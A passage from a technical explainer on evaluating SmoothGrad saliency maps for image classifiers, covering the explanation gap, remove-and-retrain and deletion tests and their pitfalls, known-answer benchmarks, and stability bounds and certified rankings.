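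Some researchers advise against using class-score gradients, but a simpler precaution is to make a log-odds map as well. If the two maps agree, the part of the score shared by all classes is not causing the highlights. If a region is bright only in the class-score map, it probably affects all the scores together and does little to decide between classes.

Log-probabilities also have a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny, very fast sine wave to the training loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. SmoothGrad protects against this because averaging removes fast ripples, but it doesn't protect against a slowly varying g. The choice of score and the averaging therefore solve different problems.

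### Whether the speckle is real

If the speckle in a plain gradient map describes the network correctly, SmoothGrad makes the map less accurate by removing it. To test whether the speckle is accurate, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values, then trained a network on the altered images. The patch was unrelated to the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps still had non-zero values inside the patch, which Kim and colleagues took as evidence that gradient maps can be "untruthful".

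Their explanation is that the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. A ReLU passes on any positive input, whether or not it helps to identify the object. If background features keep passing through ReLUs until they reach the score, the gradient at the background pixels is not zero. Repeated multiplication in the backward pass can then make small values grow from layer to layer.

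They supported this by switching off features inside the network for 100 correctly classified images. Switching off features on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes more than switching off background features did. Yet the network seemed to pass on both kinds about equally often, though they judged this by looking at the feature maps rather than by counting.

The patch experiment shows less than the word "untruthful" suggests, because a pixel can affect the score even if it carries no information about the correct label. If the network gives a patch pixel a small leftover weight of 0.01, a derivative of 0.01 is correct. The mistake would be to read it as evidence that the pixel helps to identify the object. Averaging wouldn't reliably remove such values, because a constant weight is the same in every noisy copy. Kim and colleagues also caution that some of the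 noise may not come from irrelevant features.

Their own remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass instead. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's output by the gradient from the layer above and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold high, at the 98th percentile in most comparisons, which gives sparse maps with very little background. RectGrad also multiplies the final map by the image. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) found that this hides pixels near the middle of the colour range, as in photographs of grey owls, and recommended dropping this final multiplication. Like Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad no longer computes the derivative of the score, so a clean RectGrad map can't show that the speckle was false.

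### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues make the strongest case against smoothing in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (August 2025). They argue that the speckle reflects sharp changes in the score, which are a real property of ReLU networks. A method that removes the speckle, such as SmoothGrad, therefore explains a smoother surrogate function instead of the network itself.

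They measure the graininess of a map by its expected frequency:

EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

S(ω) is the share of the map's variation that occurs at spatial frequency ω, so EF is an average frequency. If 80% of the variation is at 0.05 cycles per pixel and 20% at 0.45, EF is 0.13. Before EF is computed, each pixel's value is replaced by its rank within the map, so that a few extreme gradients can't dominate.

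The explanation gap measures how far the surrogate's gradients are from those of the network:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Here f is the network's score, f̃ is the surrogate, and the integral covers the training data. The gap for a plain gradient map is zero by definition. Most methods don't construct their surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the absolute difference between the EF of the method's map and that of the plain gradient map.

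These are their results for two small convolutional networks trained on ImageNette, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Method | EF, ReLU network | Gap proxy | EF, SoftPlus network | Gap proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
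| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad has the largest gap in the table. Its gap is much smaller on the larger ImageNet networks compared earlier, at 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the vision transformer. By this measure, the objection that SmoothGrad explains a different function applies most strongly to a plain ReLU network and very little to the transformer.

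However, the proxy compares only how grainy two maps are, not whether they highlight the same pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting or rotating a map leaves the measure unchanged, but this means a method could move every highlight from the gazelle to the grass and still have a gap of zero. The small value for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't show that its maps resemble plain gradient maps. The proxy isn't necessary for SmoothGrad, since its map already estimates the surrogate's gradient. Subtracting the plain gradient map from it and squaring the differences would estimate the gap directly, apart from some sampling error.

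Even the exact gap can overstate the difference between two functions. The rippled score t + 0.01·sin(500t) stays within about 0.01 of its smoothed version at σ = 0.01, yet the average squared difference between their slopes is 12.5. A large gap therefore shows that the gradients differ, but not that the surrogate would make different predictions.

### Training with smoother activations

Mehrpanah and colleagues would rather change the network than smooth its maps. They replace each ReLU with SoftPlus before training:

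SoftPlus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βz))

With β = 0.9, the slope of SoftPlus rises gradually, from 0.29 at z = −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.71 at 1. Larger values of β make SoftPlus more like a ReLU. The SoftPlus network's plain gradient map is already smooth, and its gap is zero because the map is computed from the network's own score.

When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the ImageNette networks for about 200 epochs, the smoother ones reached lower validation accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the starting weights, since standard ways of choosing them suit ReLUs. For their main comparison, they stopped training at 60% validation accuracy so that the networks would be of similar ability. That is far below what the standard network of Bhusal and colleagues achieved on ImageNette. The small networks also had no skip connections or batch normalisation, so their figures may not carry over to the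 classifiers people use.

Other results suggest that factors besides the activation function affect how grainy the maps are. Adding batch normalisation made them much grainier. In vision transformers trained on ImageNette, EF was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a smoother function, although the theory predicts a lower EF for GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that the theory may not fit transformers, because it relies on an approximation to simpler networks. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect on the fine detail in the maps, whereas Smilkov and colleagues thought that such training made maps visibly cleaner.

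Like training with noise, this remedy is available only if the classifier has not been trained yet. Anyone explaining an existing ReLU network still has to choose between the plain gradient and a smoothed one.

That choice depends on the size of the changes that matter. For the rippled score above, the plain slope at a peak is 6, which predicts that raising t by 0.1 will raise the score by 0.6. The smoothed slope of 1 predicts a rise of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.097. For a change of 0.0001, the plain slope gives the accurate prediction. The speckle therefore accurately describes the effect of minute changes, including the almost invisible ones that can fool a classifier, but it may not describe the effect of visible ones.

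The same comparison works on a real network. Subtracting the SmoothGrad map from the plain gradient map, with signs kept, isolates what averaging removed. We can then change the image in the direction of that difference, first slightly and then in larger steps up to about the size of σ. If the score keeps rising roughly as the plain gradient predicts, the network responds to the removed detail at a visible scale, and σ is too high. If the score stops rising after a tiny step, averaging removed only local fluctuations along that direction.

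## Checking that the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction

The removal test erases the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measures how fast the class score falls. If the classifier relies on those pixels, erasing them should lower the score faster than erasing others. The test can detect a map that passes the randomisation tests because it depends on the network's weights, but still highlights the wrong pixels.

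### Deletion and insertion scores

To get a deletion score, a program erases pixels from the most important to the least, usually by giving them a constant value such as the average colour. After each step, it records the probability of the original class. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels erased, and lower is better. An insertion score starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so higher is better.

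Suppose the probability of "gazelle" is 0.9 for the full photograph and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 after the program erases 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. The area under the curve is 0.21. If erasing pixels in random order gives 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 instead, the area is 0.41, so the map does better than chance.

Erasing a pixel measures how much it contributes to the prediction, whereas SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that pixel. If a pixel already has the fill colour, erasing it changes nothing, even if it has a large gradient and so ranks high in the SmoothGrad map. The map can therefore score lower on this test even if it describes the network's sensitivity perfectly.

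### Images unlike any in the training data

A photograph with thousands of grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by erasing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on images with 90% of the pixels erased, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information about the class, but the original network couldn't use it. A steep deletion curve may therefore show only that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network.

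Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. As they erased inputs in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they reached the informative inputs.

The early fall has a real cause, although they treat it as a mistake of the simple test. All 16 inputs share a source of random noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the other four. Those 12 inputs therefore matter to the original model. Retraining shows which inputs carry information about the class, and these may differ from the inputs a particular network uses.

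### Remove and retrain

The method that Hooker and colleagues propose is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Make a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
3. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new network from random starting weights on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
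5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map was at finding the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They also ran the reverse experiment, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and erases the rest. In total, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks.

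SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each used 15 noisy copies. For comparison, the experiment included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on two of the datasets, in per cent:

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% erased | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% erased | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
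| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

Accuracy on the original images was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101, so erasing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset. By ROAR's standard, plain gradients are worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad is even worse, despite requiring 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far better than random.

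Results on ImageNet were similar. With 90% of the pixels erased, accuracy was 66.75% for plain gradients, 63.53% for random pixels, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues conclude that ordinary SmoothGrad is no better than a single gradient and often worse.

However, keeping only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels on Birdsnap gives 64.64% accuracy, well above the 37.24% for random pixels and also above the 55.32% for SmoothGrad-Squared. Keeping only the bottom 10%, by erasing the top 90%, gives almost the same accuracy, 65.02%, so both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking contain a lot of information about the class. The ranking keeps the signs of the gradients, so the bottom 10% contains the most negative values, not the ones nearest zero.

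### What the signs do to the test

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. A pixel can have a negative value because it is evidence for another class, and that evidence can become more useful after pixels are erased.

Suppose pointed ears appear in 80 of 100 fox photographs and 40 of 100 dog photographs. The ears are evidence for "fox", so they get positive values in the maps of foxes and negative values in the maps of dogs. Erasing the pixels with the highest values removes the ears from the foxes but leaves them on the dogs. In the original photographs, 40 of the 120 animals with pointed ears are dogs. In the altered ones, only those 40 dogs still have visible pointed ears, so the retrained network can identify them with certainty.

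Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on three small datasets. When they erased the top 90% of pixels, every gradient method again did worse than random. When they kept only the top 10%, SmoothGrad beat plain gradients on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.45% with SmoothGrad's top pixels, 72.58% with the plain gradient's and 63.34% with random ones. Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10.

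Hooker and colleagues set the reverse experiment aside because it gave similar results for most methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR shows such large differences between the methods partly because it compares signed maps with squared ones. In a squared map, strongly negative pixels rank near the top, so erasing the top pixels removes evidence both for and against the prediction.

In the reverse experiment, the positions of the surviving pixels depend on the original network's output, so the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. This weakness may partly explain why a tenth of the pixels is enough for nearly full accuracy.

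### Why squaring has to come before averaging

The sign issue explains why SmoothGrad does badly in ROAR, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared does so well. When Hooker and colleagues removed the signs by squaring single gradients, without averaging, the maps were only slightly better than a random ranking. The large gain came from squaring and averaging together.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that gradients at object pixels vary from one noisy copy to the next with a standard deviation of 2, gradients at background pixels vary with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds average zero. If the gradients follow a Gaussian distribution, the chance that an object pixel ranks above a background pixel is:

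| Ranking by | Chance |
|---|---|
| Signed mean of 15 gradients | 50% |
| Square of a single gradient | 70% |
| Square of the signed mean of 15 gradients | 70% |
| Mean of 15 squared gradients | 99% |

The signed mean is no better than chance at distinguishing object pixels from background pixels, because the true average gradient is zero for both. Squaring the mean afterwards is no better than squaring one gradient, because averaging shrinks the object and background values by the same factor. Only the mean of the squares measures how large each pixel's gradients usually are, and it gets more precise with each added noisy copy of the image.

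Two observations fit this model. Hooker and colleagues report that the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient for many images, which also explains why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give such similar results. Cai and colleagues erased pixels in order of the absolute value of their averaged gradients, then retrained only the network's last layer. SmoothGrad was slightly worse than plain gradients on all three datasets (23.05% against 22.07% on MNIST, for example).

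The model assumes that gradients fluctuate more on the object than on the background, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. It also doesn't show that pixels with strongly fluctuating gradients matter to the prediction, since small, rapid variations in the score can make gradients fluctuate without changing the prediction. ROAR's results suggest that these pixels do carry information about the class, if the test is sound.

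### Blurred maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) dispute this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that a program that alters a map without access to the network, the image or the label cannot add information about the network. Blurring is such an alteration, so if it improves a map's ROAR score, the better score is not evidence that the map holds more information about the network.

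They blurred maps with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide and compared them with the originals on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (bird species). Across the three datasets, nine kinds of map and three erased fractions, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood improved the score in 74 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no clear trend.

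Such an improvement can be real despite the theorem. Blurring a grainy photograph also adds no information, but it can make the subject easier to see. If a map has random errors at each pixel and important pixels lie next to each other, averaging neighbouring pixels can make the ranking more accurate.

A test with no map at all is harder to explain away. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues erased either scattered random pixels or a single rectangle in a random position, then retrained:

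| Share erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Erasing random pixels and erasing a large rectangle both use no knowledge of the network, yet the rectangle looks far better under ROAR. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so scattered remaining pixels reveal much of what is missing. With 90% of the pixels erased at random, about 93% of all 5 × 5 patches still contain at least one original pixel. Erasing a large rectangle leaves no original pixels near most of the missing ones.

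Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for blurry maps. Total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy among the unblurred methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels erased. This correlation alone would be weak evidence of bias, because objects are compact, so an accurate map would also be fairly smooth. Together with the rectangle experiment, it suggests that a mask's shape has a large effect on the score.

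ROAD, a later variant, changes how the test fills the erased pixels to keep the shape of the mask from revealing the class. Blurry maps still tended to score better, and the Gaussian filter improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### A two-pixel counterexample

Song and colleagues use two-pixel images to prove that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all its information about the network. Each pixel is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel.

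Suppose there are two networks, one relying on the first pixel and the other on the second. An accurate map is (2, 1) for the network that uses the first pixel and (1, 2) for the one that uses the second. ROAR erases the higher-ranked pixel and retrains:

- For the network that uses the first pixel, ROAR erases the label's only source. The retrained network can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%, the best possible ROAR score.
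- For the network that uses the second pixel, ROAR leaves the first pixel in place. The retrained network reaches 100%, the worst possible score, although the map was correct.

Replacing each map (a, b) with (a + b, a + b − 0.1) turns both maps into (3, 2.9), so they can no longer be used to tell the networks apart. ROAR then erases the first pixel every time and accuracy is always 50%, so the useless map gets a perfect score for both networks.

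The example works because the altered map happens to favour the pixel that holds the label and one of the networks ignores that pixel. It proves that a better ROAR score needn't mean a better explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real classifiers. The blurring and rectangle experiments show that the problem also arises in practice.

### What remains of the case for SmoothGrad-Squared

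Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to erase whole objects, while the other methods erased more widely spread pixels. They saw this as a point in favour of the two methods, but given the rectangle experiment, it may also explain the methods' scores. Erasing half of each image with SmoothGrad-Squared left 32.98% accuracy on Birdsnap, while erasing a random rectangle of the same size left 28.2% on CUB-200. The rectangle lowered accuracy at least as much, though the two results come from different bird-species datasets and different training.

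SmoothGrad-Squared does better in this comparison when the erased area is small. On Birdsnap, erasing its top 10% of pixels gave 42.88% accuracy, against 60.11% for random pixels, a relative drop of 29%. For the 10% rectangle on CUB-200, the relative drop was only 13%. This suggests that SmoothGrad-Squared finds important parts of the bird and doesn't just make large holes. On ImageNet and Food-101, however, erasing its top 10% gave nearly the same accuracy as erasing random pixels.

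A mask borrowed from another image's SmoothGrad-Squared map would be a fairer control than scattered pixels. It would have the same typical shape and smoothness, and the same tendency to cover the middle of the picture, but no connection to the image being masked. If borrowed masks lowered accuracy almost as much as an image's own mask, the shape would explain most of the result. Until someone runs this comparison, the ROAR accuracies are weaker evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared over the signed form than they appear.

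### Newer results without retraining

Most recent comparisons go back to the simple test, which is much cheaper. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* gives insertion and deletion scores for 10,000 ImageNet images and a vision transformer:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.375 | 0.209 |
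| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen for each image | 0.412 | 0.170 |

Squaring improved insertion a lot, but the difference in deletion was within the margin of error. On ResNet-50, squaring lowered the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157, while choosing σ automatically raised it to 0.187, so the automatic choice does not always help.

The comparison may also have put signed maps at a disadvantage, because the study ranks them by the negative of the gradient, with the most negative pixels first. It bases this choice on a minus sign in its Fourier formula for the averaged gradient. But that sign cancels when the formula is applied to a rising score, whose averaged gradient must be positive. Ranking signed maps by absolute value would make the comparison more convincing.

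*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on two pixel-flipping scores, which track the network's output as the test alters the top-ranked pixels. Lower scores are better. With 50 noisy copies and 15% noise, SmoothGrad reduced the scores from 6.33 to 6.05 and from 5.91 to 5.17, and the error ranges did not overlap. Using 10% noise gave almost identical results. SmoothGrad therefore beats a single gradient in this simple removal test, the opposite of the ROAR result. ROAR retrains the network, but it also used 15 copies instead of 50, so retraining may not be the only reason for the difference.

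Smoothing can help other methods too. Cai and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did little better than random on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet, while a version averaged over noise did well. They suggest that Integrated Gradients misses interactions between pixels because it follows a straight path from the baseline. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)², where Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to both pixels at (1, 1). But averaging the derivatives over symmetric noise also gives zero at that point, so the example doesn't explain why smoothing helped.

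### Tests with a known answer

Another way to avoid the problems of erasing pixels is to build images whose informative pixels are known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, compares SmoothGrad, run with 50 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.15, with other methods on two benchmarks of such images.

XAI-TRIS has 8 × 8 images containing a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, that determines the class. In the linear task, the shape makes its pixels brighter. In the multiplicative task, it multiplies the random background. In a third task, it appears in a different place and orientation each time. CLEVR-XAI has realistic scenes with metal and rubber objects, and the network classifies each scene by which material dominates.

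The table shows how often the map's brightest pixel lies on the target, and how much of the combined area of target and highlights the two share:

| Task | Brightest pixel, plain gradient | Brightest pixel, SmoothGrad | Overlap, plain gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 58% | 0.201 | 0.181 |
| Multiplicative | 30% | 45% | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| Moving shape | 77% | 76% | 0.225 | 0.242 |
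| CLEVR-XAI | 28% | 11% | 0.124 | 0.179 |

SmoothGrad helped most in the multiplicative task, where a pixel's gradient depends on the random background. It did slightly worse than the plain gradient in the linear task, where the gradients already highlight the shape. On CLEVR-XAI, it had the best overlap with the objects of all the methods, but its brightest pixel hit them less than 16% of the time, which is the rate for a random map, so the broad pattern of a SmoothGrad map is more reliable than its brightest pixel for these scenes.

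XAI-TRIS also has a task in which the class depends on whether pixel values differ from one another, so the gradients average out to zero. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel was on the shape 33% of the time, compared with 21% for the plain gradient. Katakam reports negative overlaps for this task, but an overlap of areas cannot be negative, so those figures are best left aside.

Benchmarks with known answers show where the relevant information is, but the network may not use it. The XAI-TRIS networks were right between 80% and 94% of the time, so some may have missed part of the shape. The benchmarks can still be used to check deletion scores. In the linear task, Grad-CAM had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.442 against 0.466 for both SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, although the brightest pixel in its map was never on the shape. On CLEVR-XAI, the plain gradient and a random map both had a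 deletion score of 0.479, and SmoothGrad had 0.482.

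## Checking that the map is stable under small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a saliency map should be stable, meaning that it should change little when the image changes little. They support this with the kind of case in which a classifier labels two identical-looking tissue images as malignant, but the saliency map marks a different region in each. A doctor who wants to use the map to decide where to take a biopsy then has no way to choose between the two regions.

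An unstable map can still be correct. In the earlier two-pixel example, S = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, the plain gradient is (0, 1) at x₁ = 0.48 and (2, 1) at x₁ = 0.52. Both maps describe the network accurately, because a ReLU switches on between the two images. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise attribute the fragility in their results to the network, since the plain gradient correctly measures the sensitivity at each image. That sensitivity is useful for studying how to fool a classifier, but the instability is a problem when one map is supposed to explain the prediction for every image that looks the same.

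### Invisible changes to a photograph

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They compared maps by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels two maps shared. They produced the maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image back through the network.

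Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value in the image by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left less than 30% of the map's top 1,000 pixels still in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however, and a highlight that moves by one pixel can lose all overlap with its old position without a viewer noticing.

Targeted changes of the same size altered the map far more. A program adjusted the image up to 300 times in whichever direction changed the map most, and kept only versions that the network still gave the original label. Finding that direction requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the program replaced ReLU with SoftPlus for this calculation and then tested the images on the original network. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the map's highlights to a cloud above the truck.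 Maps from Integrated Gradients were the hardest to alter.

Targeted changes are so strong partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the score depends on a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 1/388. Raising every value by 0.01 moves the sum by 3.88. If each value instead rises or falls by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by only 0.01. If the score is a curved function of the sum, the larger move changes the gradient much more. Ghorbani and colleagues use a model like this, but every derivative in it changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only if the score combines several such sums with different weights, as deep networks do.

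Work cited by Bhusal and colleagues shows that people can also alter a network so that its maps become misleading while its predicted labels stay the same.

### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tried a change that does not affect the network's output. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value in MNIST, so black went from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0, and then adjusted the constant terms in the network's first layer to cancel the shift.

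For example, a unit that computes 2x gives 1.6 at x = 0.8. After the shift, x is −0.2 and the unit computes 2x + 2, which is still 1.6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input drops from 1.6 to −0.4.

| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unchanged |
| Guided Backpropagation | Unchanged |
| PatternNet, which looks for the input patterns that activate each unit | Unchanged |
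| Gradient times input | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Unchanged |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed |

SmoothGrad gets the same result on this test as the method it averages. It passes with plain gradients, because the gradients are the same when the same noise is added to the original and shifted images.

A black baseline worked here only because the shift was the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a checkered pattern and again adjusted the network to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

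These failures arise partly because gradient times input measures each pixel's contribution relative to the value 0, which was black before the shift and white afterwards. The two maps therefore use different baselines, and a user who doesn't know how the program encodes pixels can't tell which baseline a map uses.

### How averaging limits the change

Averaging over noise limits how fast a map can change, even if the score itself jumps. Take a score f between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. Applying Stein's lemma a second time gives the second derivative of the smoothed function along any direction of length 1:

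E[f(x + ε)·(z² − 1)]/σ²

Here z is the noise along that direction divided by σ, so it has a standard Gaussian distribution. The factor z² − 1 is positive when z is beyond ±1 and negative in between. The average is therefore largest if f is 1 wherever z is beyond ±1 and 0 everywhere else. It then equals twice the standard Gaussian density at 1, or about 0.48. Swapping the ones and zeros gives −0.48. Since the second derivative stays within ±0.48/σ² in every direction,

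‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f_σ(x′)‖ ≤ (0.48/σ²)·‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In other words, the map changes by at most 0.48/σ² times the change in the image. The same reasoning shows that the length of the map itself is at most 0.40/σ.

| σ | Largest change in the map per unit of change in the image | Largest possible length of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 194 | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | 48 | 4.0 |
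| 0.15 | 21.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Doubling σ cuts the first limit to a quarter but also halves the largest possible map. The limit relative to the size of the map, which is what matters for a ranking, therefore falls only by half.

For photographs, the limit is often too loose to guarantee anything. At σ = 0.15, changing a single colour value by one brightness level changes the map by at most 0.08. But changing all 150,528 values by one level is a change of length 1.5, for which the limit is 33, even though two maps of length 2.7 can't differ by more than 5.3. The limit is higher still for class scores, which are not confined to a range of 1. If the score can vary by 30, the limit is 30 times as large.

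In the two-pixel example, the first pixel's value jumps from 0 to 2 without smoothing, but rises only from 0.84 to 1.16 under SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1. The other pixel's value stays at 1, so the ranking still reverses. Averaging makes the values change less, but a small change to the image can still reverse the order of nearly tied pixels.

### Theorems about SmoothGrad's robustness

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the length of the network's gradient never exceeds G, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most G/(2σ) times the change in the image.

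The constant in the bound G/(2σ) is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, so the bound is 0.5/σ, but the SmoothGrad value at x = 0 rises at a rate of 0.80/σ. The proof omits a factor of 2 when it converts an integral into a standard distance between probability distributions. Replacing G/(2σ) with 0.80·G/σ corrects the theorem, and the main conclusion that more noise makes the exact average more stable still holds.

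The corrected limit is tighter than 0.48/σ² when G is below about 0.6/σ (4 at σ = 0.15). If the score oscillates rapidly, G can be very large, and 0.48/σ² is then the more useful limit.

The experiments accompanying the theorem used tables of numbers, including data on company bankruptcies and online shopping, rather than images. For each test case, Agarwal and colleagues made ten slightly altered copies and recorded the largest difference between a copy's explanation and the original's. The average of these differences fell towards zero as the number of noisy samples grew, and levelled off at about 200 samples.

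Explanations with a smaller σ became stable with fewer samples. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the exact average. With few samples, much of the difference between two explanations is sampling error, which tends to be smaller when the noise covers a smaller neighbourhood.

### Certified rankings

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee that at least a certain number of the top-ranked pixels stay at the top after any change to the image up to a chosen length ρ. This guarantee is closer to what a viewer sees.

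Ordinary SmoothGrad gets almost no guarantee of stability. The certification method needs values between 0 and 1, so each noisy copy's map uses absolute gradients scaled to a maximum of 1. With 50 copies, two pixels' values must differ by 0.79 to certify that one will stay above the other, after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence. Using 8,192 copies cuts the required gap to about 0.06, but the guarantees were still very weak. Capping just the top 1% of values helped a great deal, so a few extreme gradients were probably pushing all the other scaled values close to zero.

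Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives the top 10% of values in each noisy copy's map a 1 and the rest a 0, then averages. A pixel's final value p is thus the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top 10%. After any change of length ρ or less, the pixel is sure to rank at least as high as every pixel whose original share was no more than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 2ρ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. For example, with p = 0.7, ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.15, the result is 0.55. A pixel that reached the top 10% in 70% of the copies will stay above one that did so in 50%. Allowing for sampling error with 8,192 copies lowers the threshold from 0.55 to 0.48, and the guarantee for that pair is lost.

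The ImageNet certificates used ρ = 0.03, which allows only very small changes. In an ordinary image file, 58 of the 150,528 values could each change by one brightness level. The changes of ±8 that Ghorbani and colleagues made are about 400 times as large, measured the same way.

Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps directly on CIFAR-10. A slightly relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad was much more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as SmoothGrad-Squared. The reason to choose the sparsified version is therefore its guarantee, which is useful mainly when someone needs a proof that the map is stable under tiny changes and can compute thousands of gradients per map.

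### A stable map can be useless

A map that always marks the centre of the picture is perfectly stable, but it explains nothing because it doesn't depend on the image or the network. An edge detector is also fairly stable, and it doesn't depend on the network either. Stability is therefore worth checking only for a map that has already passed the randomisation and removal tests.

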